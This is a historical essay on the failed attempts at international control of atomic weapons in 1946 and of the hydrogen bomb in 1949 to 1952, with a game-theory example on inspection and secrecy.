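Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought the order of steps in the American plan was unfair to Moscow. In a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, he argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, which were American ignorance of how far its atomic research had got and of how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet Wallace wrote that it wanted to see both Soviet cards immediately, before deciding whether to go on with the game.

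The consultants' own assurances support him. They told American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position" with regard to atomic weapons. Moscow could have stopped handing over factories at that point, but it could not have taken back what it had disclosed early on about the locations of its mines and laboratories, which would also have helped anyone planning to bomb them.

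There were also serious arguments for Baruch's terms. He had proposed that the charter fix the stages, or at least the rules for moving from one to the next. Once governments had ratified it, Washington could not lawfully have obtained Soviet disclosures and then abandoned the plan. This protection was imperfect because the proposals the UNAEC adopted in December let the commission decide when each stage was complete, and most of its members sided with the United States.

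There was also a technical reason to begin with uranium: if the Americans had handed over Oak Ridge while the Soviet Union still had unknown mines, the Authority could never have been sure that it controlled the supply. The Americans would have made disclosures of their own at the start that they could not take back, and Acheson's committee estimated that these might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year programme.

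The American army was also shrinking. By April 1946 it had discharged nearly seven million people, according to Wu, and the bomb seemed more important to the country's defence as the troops went home. Baruch told the UNAEC that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon.

These arguments justify an early survey better than they justify making bombs in the meantime. Barnard and his colleagues had distinguished between steps that had to come first for the system to work and steps that governments could arrange as they liked. They put the fate of the American plants and bombs in the second group. Acheson's committee also left open when production should stop.

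The United States could therefore have offered to stop making bombs on the day the treaty came into force, while geologists began their survey. It had only about nine bombs at the time. The offer would have given Moscow an immediate concession, and if the survey had failed, the Americans could have restarted their plants. Baruch instead delayed the halt until controls were working and penalties were in place. Wallace was right that this order favoured the United States more than the technology required.

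### The veto

By the end of 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had narrowed their quarrel over the veto to whether it should apply to punishing violations. In the autumn Molotov had accepted that no country should be able to veto the daily work of inspectors. Gromyko confirmed this in December, according to *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) in the *New York Herald Tribune*. But Gromyko said that removing the veto on punishment would contradict the United Nations Charter and undermine the Security Council. Baruch said that only would-be violators wanted to keep it, a remark Gromyko called "light-minded".

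Baruch's best argument for fixing penalties in advance was that there might be little time to respond to a violation. If a country that seized a plant could have a bomb in a year, the others could not spend months debating what to do. Fixed penalties might also deter it from trying.

But it is hard to see how the clause would have worked against a great power. Punishing the Soviet Union or the United States for building a bomb could easily have meant a world war, and no voting rule would have made governments more willing to start one. They also had another legal route, since the American-backed proposals noted that a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence, which the Charter lets them exercise without waiting for a vote.

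The clause's disadvantage for Moscow was more obvious. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations, and the veto was its only sure protection against a majority that might authorise action against it. Baruch was asking for a large concession to gain a power that he could probably never have used against the Soviet Union, the country he had most in mind.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

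The commission made more progress on science than on politics. In July its delegates asked a committee of scientists, one from each of the twelve member countries, whether effective control was possible. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the committee unanimously concluded on 26 September that the available facts gave no basis for supposing that control was "not technologically feasible". It left the political question to others. The Soviet member voted in favour but called most of the conclusions hypothetical, because the committee had only limited information.

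Baruch pressed for a decision before the year ended, when several countries were due to leave the commission. On 5 December he presented findings and recommendations based on the American plan. Gromyko asked for more time and stopped taking part in the debate on 17 December. Three days later the commission accepted the principles behind Baruch's proposals and told a working committee to put them into its report.

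Gromyko returned on 30 December to ask the delegates to go through the American proposals item by item and to begin work on a ban without delay. The Australian delegate complained that this took them back to where they had stood in June. That afternoon the commission adopted the report by ten votes to none. Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled the same count home that evening in *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*.

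Some accounts date the vote to 31 December or place it in the Security Council, probably because the commission's report, in the UN record, is dated 31 December and addressed to the Council. The Council did not adopt the plan. Wu recounts that it sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. In May 1948 the commission reported a stalemate, and the talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

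## Could Washington and Moscow have accepted any agreement?

Throughout the talks at the United Nations, Soviet scientists were working on a bomb and the United States was making more bombs. A fairer plan would have helped only if both governments had preferred some workable agreement to having the bomb themselves.

### Stalin's decisions to build

Stalin committed himself to a bomb in two steps, the first on 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. The State Defence Committee, which he chaired, ordered physicists to resume work on uranium that day. Igor Kurchatov, a physicist from Leningrad, became the project's scientific director in 1943. The project had about 20 scientists, which made it an inexpensive precaution.

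On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of his secret police, to build a bomb as fast as possible. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, said in the American Experience interview *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the Manhattan Project, although the war had left much of the country in ruins.

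Stalin ordered work on a Soviet bomb three weeks before Stimson proposed a direct offer to Moscow and ten months before Baruch's speech. Any American offer would therefore have had to persuade him to stop a programme already under way. He does not seem to have feared an arms race much. He expected to catch up, or to make up the difference with larger conventional forces.

Soviet leaders were fairly open about their intentions. Truman had said in a speech that the United States would keep the bomb until the world could safely outlaw it. Molotov replied in a public speech in November 1945 that no country could keep a technical secret for long, and that the Soviet Union would have "atomic energy and many other things, too" (Resis, 1988, *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946*).

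### Stalin and Molotov's cables

Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes cables from Stalin's personal files that show some of how he and Molotov handled the 1946 talks. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Beria was running the Soviet bomb project, and his committee apparently helped write the delegation's instructions for the talks on banning the bomb.

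Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov cabled him that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out control. Molotov suggested adding a call for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later. He asked only that atomic inspection be separate from the inspection of ordinary arms, because he expected the first to be permanent and the second temporary.

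This was a real change from Gromyko's June draft, which had no inspectors, but it committed Stalin to very little because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Molotov had proposed the addition to answer criticism. Holloway warns that Stalin and Molotov's careful attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also had an incentive to appear reasonable while they caught up, since that would limit the political advantage Washington could gain from its monopoly.

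Later Soviet offers were also limited. In June 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed periodic inspection of mines and plants that would remain in national hands. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a November 1948 draft directive to Soviet diplomats rejected quotas on atomic production unless governments also banned atomic weapons. Drawing on the work of several historians, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Stalin was set against foreign inspection or monitoring missions on Soviet soil and was unlikely to accept any form of international control.

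Gromyko reached the same conclusion forty years later. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. A recollection after so long is weak evidence, though it fits the order of August 1945. If Gromyko's second remark is right, Stalin may have refused partly because he expected the Americans to refuse.

The Soviet record is too thin to settle whether Moscow could have accepted an agreement. In a survey of his sources for the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994), Holloway wrote that historians could not yet see the most important collections from Stalin's time. Memoirs were unreliable. A 1988 volume of recollections about Kurchatov never mentioned Beria, and Kurchatov's former deputy attributed to scientific intuition choices that Kurchatov had based on intelligence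 reports. More documents have come out since, but the 1946 cables are mostly about tactics and wording, and Stalin does not discuss in any of them what terms might have persuaded him to stop work on the bomb.

### American confidence in a long monopoly

Many American officials thought they had little to gain from an agreement because they expected to keep their lead. According to a wartime joke in Washington, the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. As late as 1948, Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to match the Manhattan Project, calling the comparison "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

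The air force was just as confident, and in 1946 it expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a fleet of bombers that could carry atomic weapons. That November it dismissed reports in the Berlin press that Soviet engineers were copying the American B-29, but three of the copies appeared at an air show near Moscow the following year.

Other officials disagreed. Bush and Conant had predicted a Soviet bomb within about four years, and Lilienthal thought Groves went too far. Truman told Congress in October 1945 that foreign research could catch up "in time". Time's *International Heads Up* called this the most important point in his message. But "in time" could mean four years or twenty, and an official who expected twenty had much less reason to compromise.

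Groves based his estimate partly on how much usable uranium the Soviet Union could get. In June 1944 the American and British governments had set up the Combined Development Trust, which Groves chaired, to buy up the world's rich ores. That September the Belgian government agreed to sell them the output of its mine in the Congo, then the richest known, though Sweden later declined a similar deal. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to use it quickly.

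The buying programme was an attempt to get the main benefit of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, control of uranium, without sharing it. If it had worked, Washington would hardly have needed a treaty. But Soviet troops had captured more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which Kurchatov thought saved his project about a year. Soviet engineers then opened mines in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. The trust probably slowed the Soviet project, but it made American officials more confident than the geology justified.

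### The Red Army and Congress

American officials who expected a shorter monopoly could still see the bomb as necessary for defence, because the shrinking American army could not have held western Europe against the Red Army. Groves argued that the country should give up the bomb only after an enforceable ban on war, which he did not expect. The United States had so few bombs in mid-1946 that its arsenal was a much weaker counterweight to the Red Army than many people supposed. But Truman could hardly have told the public this, and the bomb still seemed to offer diplomatic influence.

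Washington's support for international control was also unreliable. The Department of Energy describes Stimson and Byrnes as "the two poles of an uncertain and divided policy" after Hiroshima, and each changed his mind as his view of Moscow changed. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and soon regretted the choice. Meanwhile, Congress was fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Many Republicans sided with the army, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight probably made opinion on international control more partisan too.

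By then newspapers were reporting on Soviet atomic spies. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that this publicity made it "political suicide" for Truman to support any plan that meant trusting Moscow and giving up the American atomic monopoly, according to a Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*.

Recent work suggests that Truman's views were not the main obstacle. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman associated the bomb with the slaughter of civilians and hoped to see it outlawed in his lifetime, but that domestic and international politics left him little room to act. Reviewing the book in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Ross (2026) adds that Truman thought neither an arms race nor a cold war was inevitable. Ross counts Baruch's appointment and Truman's support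 for nuclear tests among Truman's missteps. In July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

In another review, *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder describes the book's Truman as a president who made small decisions one at a time and ended up with results he had not wanted. If Wellerstein is right, a change in Truman's attitude would not have been enough to produce an agreement, because Congress, the military and his own negotiator would also have had to change their positions.

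### Why inspectors have to be both effective and safe

Even two governments that both want an arms control agreement may be unable to find one. In principle, they could agree on whatever settlement an arms race would have produced and save the money they would have spent on it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom do because inspectors checking for cheating also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, because without this risk a government with nothing to hide could let inspectors go anywhere.

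Their model has two players, a monitor and a builder. In each round the monitor either offers a division of what they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It then secretly decides whether to fund a weapons programme, which may fail. The monitor may miss a programme but never detects one that does not exist. This assumption is generous for 1946, when inspectors would have raised many false alarms.

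For an agreement to work, inspection must reveal enough that the builder would rather comply than cheat in secret, but not so much that the monitor would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If inspectors could learn only whether the builder was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the monitor would catch any cheating immediately and be no worse off than without an agreement.

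An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union are dividing 100 points of benefits. Without an agreement they race, which uses up 10 points and leaves the Americans with 60 and the Soviets with 30. If the Soviets got a bomb, their share would be 70. A secret programme uses up 1 of their points a year and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, so it would take five years on average. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that both governments value future years as much as the present.

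The Americans will not accept less than the 60 points they would get from a race, so they can offer the Soviets at most 40. Let d be the chance that inspectors detect a programme in a year in which it has not yet succeeded. If the Soviets cheat for one year, they expect:

−1 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × [30d + 40(1 − d)] = 45 − 8d

Complying is worth 40, so they have no reason to cheat if d is at least 62.5 per cent.

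The Soviets could also expel the inspectors and build openly. That option is worth −1 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30, or 37 points, to them, so an agreement must give them at least 37 and the Americans at most 63. If inspectors learn enough to make a race worth more than 63 to the Americans, no division can satisfy both sides. An agreement is therefore possible only if inspection improves the American position in a race by at most 3 points.

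Now suppose that the Americans can detect 20 per cent of programmes without any inspectors, and that each further 10 percentage points also shifts some of the value of a race from the Soviets to them:

| Points shifted to the Americans for each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest rate that is safe for the Soviets | Is an agreement possible? |
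|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 69% | 80% | Yes |
| 1 | 77% | 50% | No |

The minimum rises down the table because better-informed Americans would demand a larger share, leaving less to reward Soviet compliance. In the last row, inspection good enough for the Americans is too dangerous for the Soviets, even though both would be better off without a race.

### The trade-off in 1946

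The technology of 1946 was fairly favourable to inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that plants for making fissile material are large, few and slow, so a ban on making it is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons. But the Soviet Union was about the hardest country to inspect. The state ran its industry and press, and inspectors looking for hidden uranium plants would also have seen arms factories, damaged cities and possible targets for American bombers.

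In 1951 CIA analysts concluded that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. Because Soviet society was so closed, they expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, but they expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" on atomic research. In a 1963 paper for the American arms control agency, cited in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, analysts thought Moscow mainly worried that inspectors would find targets. Both documents came after 1946, but Moscow had at least as much to fear that year, when only the United States had the bomb.

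Soviet officials might have been less afraid of inspectors from an international body. The Atomic Development Authority would have been such a body, but Moscow had good reason to expect a Western majority to control it. Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows that fear of international inspectors can be reasonable. The CIA penetrated inspection teams there while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it still obstructed visits to Saddam's palaces and to the office that protected him. Stalin had a further reason to obstruct inspectors because, unlike Saddam by then, he had a bomb programme to hide.

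Negotiators can sometimes limit the secrets that inspection reveals. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors at a missile factory to use a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. A similar device seems unlikely to have worked in 1946, because the Americans knew very little about Soviet uranium, and inspectors confined to known sites could not have found a secret mine.

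An agreement that let each side keep, say, a hundred weapons would have needed less inspection than a total ban. But it would have required Washington to approve a Soviet bomb, and Moscow to accept legal limits while it was far behind. Neither government proposed such an agreement in 1946.

Mistaken American beliefs caused another difficulty. Groves expected the Soviets to need twenty years, which in the example above means a 5 per cent chance of success each year. That lowers the minimum detection rate needed to deter cheating, before inspectors reveal anything else, from 62.5 to about 5 per cent. Officials who believed Groves should have been content with very light inspection, but an agreement based on his estimate would have been far too weak to stop the real Soviet programme.

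### What the historians disagree about

Holloway, Craig and Radchenko, and Zaidi and Dafoe all doubt that better American policy would have produced an agreement. According to a notice in Amok Dispatch, Holloway doubts in *Stalin and the Bomb* that American restraint would have swayed Stalin, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality". Craig and Radchenko think the Baruch Plan was bound to fail, largely because of American politics. The Times Higher Education reviewer adds that Stimson had no counterpart in Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection that would have satisfied the Americans without looking to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival.

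Other historians put more weight on American leaders' choices, as Sherwin does in criticising Roosevelt's silence. Bernstein blames American secrecy and the attempt to keep the monopoly, and notes that American scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on civilian control at home than on examining the plans for international control. But he concludes that neither government was ready to take the risks that the other required. Larry Gerber sees the Baruch Plan as part of a wider American attempt to shape the postwar world on American terms.

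The writer James Chace was more hopeful. In a 1996 essay, which survives in part as Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), he argued that the two countries "might well have reached an agreement" if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson's advice. Washington could have offered Stalin a loan. In September 1945 he told visiting American congressmen that he hoped for six billion dollars, as Resis describes, but American leaders never offered a loan in return for limits on atomic work.

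Much of this disagreement depends on the date. By 1946 Soviet opposition alone was probably enough to defeat any plan, since Stalin had ordered a bomb whatever resources it took and would not let foreigners search his country. But he gave that order in response to the American decision to bomb Hiroshima. Historians who stress American choices have a stronger case for 1944 and early 1945, when Stalin had only a small programme and nobody had asked him what he would accept. From August 1945 the second premise almost certainly fails for any agreement with thorough inspection. There is too little evidence to say whether it holds before then.

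### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe think international control would have required very different historical circumstances. Following the historian Vladislav Zubok, they mention the possibility that Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors might have been more accommodating. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that changes of leadership can make arms control possible. But a new leader would have had to stop the bomb project and let inspectors in, and Beria, who ran the project, would have been one of the contenders for power. When Stalin did die, in March 1953, his successors soon accepted an armistice in Korea, but they also tested a hydrogen bomb that August.

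A fair bargain would have been easier to find if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, because neither would have had to give up an advantage first. In 1945, that would have required both countries or neither to have the bomb, and either a smaller Red Army or a larger American one. The two countries did agree to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal, but by then each had thousands of warheads. For them to be equal without an arms race, the bomb would probably have had to arrive later, after both had recovered from the war.

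Leaders might also have accepted an agreement if they had been much more afraid of an arms race. Bohr, Bush and Stimson already feared one, so it is easy to imagine Truman sharing their fear, but Stalin would have had to share it too. American officials would also have had to stop believing that their monopoly would last long. The first Soviet test ended that belief in 1949, but the American arsenal then grew much faster than before. Fear of a rival's bomb can lead a government to build faster as well as to seek limits.

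The most promising change would have been a settlement in Europe. Britain and France built nuclear weapons, but neither raced against the United States, because they did not expect to fight it. If Washington and Moscow had trusted each other as much, they might have stopped at a few hundred weapons each without any inspectors. But a settlement would have required Stalin to allow governments in Poland and Romania that he did not control, or Truman to accept governments that the Red Army had imposed. In October 1945 Truman publicly promised never to recognise such governments.

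## The proposal to renounce the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet test in 1949, the United States and the Soviet Union could still have agreed not to add the hydrogen bomb to their arsenals. Under such an agreement, called a standstill, each side refrains from the first test of a new weapon for as long as the other does. This would have required much less than the plans of 1946 did, because neither side would have given up anything it already had, but at most it could have kept the arms race smaller.

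### What the new weapon added

American physicists called the proposed hydrogen bomb the Super. Its main fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, is cheap and has no critical mass, so in principle the bomb could be as large as an aircraft or ship could carry.

The physicists expected the hydrogen bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the atomic bombs of 1949 and to damage 20 to 100 times the area. The damaged area increases less than the energy because a blast spreads in three dimensions and a city is nearly flat. The radius of damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power of the energy. A thousandfold increase in energy gives ten times the radius and 100 times the area.

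Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. An Atomic Energy Commission paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* put the chance of success at better than even and the minimum time at about three years.

### The advisers' report of October 1949

On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the American Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the Super to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met at the end of the month, and none would endorse a high-priority programme. In their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949), they all hoped that "by one means or another" the development of such weapons could be avoided.

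Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They argued that a bomb of this size could not be used without killing a vast number of civilians. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, American atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a Super. They hoped that American restraint would set an example, but they gave no reason to think that Stalin would follow it.

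Fermi and Rabi signed a separate statement calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted the president to say publicly that developing it was wrong and, at the same time, to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build it. The committee's joint report describes this minority view as making American restraint conditional on the Soviet response.

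The eight advisers wanted to limit how powerful a single bomb could be, but they were content for the number of bombs to grow, and none of them proposed a smaller nuclear programme. The same report recommends studying new plants to produce fissile material, working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and developing "boosters", fission bombs that burn a little fusion fuel.

### A promise that outsiders could check

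Governments could not have relied on the imaginary promise of 1939 because they had no way to detect a breach in time. For the hydrogen bomb, however, Fermi and Rabi thought it "highly probable" that other countries could detect a test from outside, even without any control machinery. United States aircraft had just detected the first Soviet bomb test by picking up its radioactive debris. The committee also reported that only a full test would show whether a hydrogen bomb design worked. A government that wanted a reliable bomb would therefore have had to run a test that other countries would probably detect.

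Collecting dust by aircraft over the Pacific also avoided the trade-off between transparency and security. It revealed nothing about Soviet factories or bomber targets, and it would not have required Stalin to admit any inspectors.

A country that cheated also stood to gain less than in 1939, because the other side already had atomic bombs to retaliate with. And a first test would not immediately provide a usable weapon. The device the Americans prepared for 1952 weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need another 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile.

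Detection would have missed almost everything that came before the test:

| Activity | Visible from outside? | Forbidden by the pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and design | No | Yes, if they count as development |
| Making fusion fuel | Hardly | Only if meant for a hydrogen bomb, since boosters use it too |
| Testing a boosted fission bomb | Yes, but hard to classify | No |
| Full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes |
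| Building bombs without a test | No | Yes, though nobody could be sure they would work |

The pledge forbade more than anyone could check. McGeorge Bundy, who had been secretary to a government panel on the subject in 1952 and later advised President Kennedy, suggested a narrower version in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Each government would have promised only not to set off fusion explosions large enough to release debris beyond its borders, and theoretical work could have continued. Outsiders could have verified this promise, but both governments could still have prepared a test and waited.

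A later moratorium on nuclear testing shows the danger. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and within two months it had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons (equal to 50 million tons of TNT), the largest ever tested. Western governments detected the explosions easily but had not detected the preparations.

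### Truman's decision

The commissioners split three to two against the Super. On 19 November Truman asked Acheson, by now secretary of state, to study the question with the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The three met only twice. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they expected the Soviet Union to follow an American example. The military chiefs sent Truman a paper arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and by 19 January he had told his staff that the paper made good sense.

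On 31 January 1950 the committee recommended that Truman go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. By Bundy's account the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the decision that day and secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, building the bomb or renouncing it alone, but he blames the process for leaving out a third, which Fermi and Rabi had suggested. There is no record that anyone asked them to explain their idea, and Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Secrecy was partly to blame, since the advisers kept quiet while Strauss and his allies lobbied. Oppenheimer also warned a State Department colleague that any plan less strict than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too much dissent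 to win approval in time. The demand for thorough inspection had become a reason not to consider Fermi and Rabi's proposed agreement, even though it did not need such inspection.

### A second attempt in 1952

Early in 1951 physicists at Los Alamos found a hydrogen bomb design that looked workable, and they began preparing a full-scale test for 1 November 1952. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of five consultants on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Bush was a member.

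The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record a discussion on 6 May of a general standstill in armaments. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, thought a standstill nearly impossible because the two sides would have to agree on what counted as parity in replacements, training and much else. Bush suggested something simpler, though only as an illustration. The United States could offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance, and it would find out whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting their territory. Another official, John Ferguson, objected that the offer would undercut the American position at the United Nations, which was that disclosure and verification must come first.

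In June the panel heard opposite predictions about Moscow, recorded in minutes that Bundy sent to an absent member (*Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, 1952). A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay American work because the Soviets would build hydrogen bombs in any case. A scientist replied that an American success was bound to stimulate Soviet work, and that the Soviet Union might not have gone ahead without it. Neither man could have known that Stalin had already ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

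In a report finished around the beginning of September, the panel urged the government to postpone the test and seek a mutual ban. The panel argued that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible, and that hydrogen bombs would help the Soviet Union more than the United States because America and its allies had more large cities to lose. Nitze answered that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it.

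Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American weapons programme, later examined that danger. In Bundy's summary, York concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test, they would have had plenty of time to match it, and their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime. Bundy finds the technical argument convincing but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage.

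The panel had almost no allies left. According to a note in Acheson's files at the Truman Library (1952), its members wondered whether to submit a report because they feared it would leak. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who had opposed the Super in 1950, asked in September 1952 for the test to be postponed. But *Weekly Document: Bethe Argues Against Mike Test* (2012) explains that he was worried about the presidential election three days after the test, and by then considered the bomb inevitable. In October Acheson and the secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's proposal, which Truman never saw, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers.

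| Date | Country | Explosive power | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | First full-scale hydrogen device, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| Mid-November 1952 | United States | 0.5 megatons | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 megatons | Layered bomb, part fission and part fusion |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | First full hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

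The layered bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 was almost 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, according to sakharov.space, but the Americans had already exploded a more powerful bomb that used no fusion. If the Soviet test of 1955 is the proper comparison with the American test of 1952, the Soviet Union was three years behind. The layered bomb would also have complicated a pledge to renounce the hydrogen bomb, since Soviet diplomats could have called it a boosted fission bomb.

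### How Stalin would have read American restraint

In a 1989 article on the panel, Barton Bernstein asked whether its defeat was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. Whether there was any opportunity depends on how the Soviet Union would have responded. The chance of persuading the US government was very small by 1952, when the test was months away and both responsible secretaries were opposed. It was somewhat larger in 1949, when nobody had a workable design and the president had not committed himself.

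Soviet scientists had started work on a hydrogen bomb well before Truman's decision. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, a small group of theorists began calculations in June 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the American design. Stalin had a translation within weeks, and on 10 June the government ordered scientists to study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. It also set up a second group of theorists that included 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov. By that autumn he had thought of the layered design.

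Soviet leaders took Fuchs's papers as proof of an intensive American effort, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. In fact, the Soviet Union was racing against a programme, the Super, that had a low priority in the United States at the time, and the design Fuchs described turned out to be a dead end.

American restraint in 1950 could not have prevented the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, which had already begun, but might have slowed it. Soviet weapons scientists had recommended the next steps in June 1949, but Goncharov reports that Beria made no new administrative decisions until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement hurried the programme, although Beria had also been busy with the first Soviet atomic test for part of that time. York thought that without the American example the first full Soviet hydrogen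 bomb would most likely have come in 1957 or 1958.

Sakharov was much more pessimistic. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity". Either way, he thought, they would have avoided the trap and exploited the mistake. He knew the Soviet programme from the inside, and by the time he wrote this he had no wish to flatter the Soviet government. But in 1949 he was a young theorist with no part in Stalin's decisions. In the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he recalls that his position in those years was practically a mirror image of that of Edward Teller, the Super's main American advocate.

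His judgement is most damaging to the majority's plan, under which the United States would have stopped alone. Stalin could have exploited that without giving anything up. Under a mutual pledge, he could have exploited American restraint only until his scientists needed a test, and the Americans would then have resumed their own work. But he might well have signed, continued in secret and tested when ready. He would also have had reason to suspect the Americans of the same, since he knew from Fuchs that they had been working on the weapon in secret for years. A pledge could therefore probably have delayed the hydrogen bomb by a few years, but a permanent halt looks unlikely.

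### Whether the race would have been smaller

A lasting standstill would have reduced the total explosive power of the two arsenals, but perhaps not the number of weapons in them. The area a bomb damages grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its yield, so one 10-megaton bomb damages about as much ground as seven half-megaton bombs. Air force planners without hydrogen bombs might therefore have asked for more of the smaller bombs. The reactors that made fusion fuel could have made plutonium instead. Galison and Bernstein (1989) list the possible loss to the ordinary atomic arsenal among the issues in the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

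Renouncing the hydrogen bomb would have protected people in cities less than its greater power over fission bombs suggests. An expert told the 1952 panel that one fission bomb was by then enough to destroy any American city except a few of the largest. Renunciation might have helped more by keeping long-range missiles less effective. Early ones were inaccurate and could not lift much, and light hydrogen warheads made them far more useful.

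### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They monitored one another from outside, without inspectors, much as Fermi and Rabi had proposed, and the ban held. This is good evidence that a pledge of this kind could have been checked in 1949, but much weaker evidence that Stalin would have accepted one, because by 1963 both superpowers had large hydrogen bombs and the treaty let them continue testing underground.

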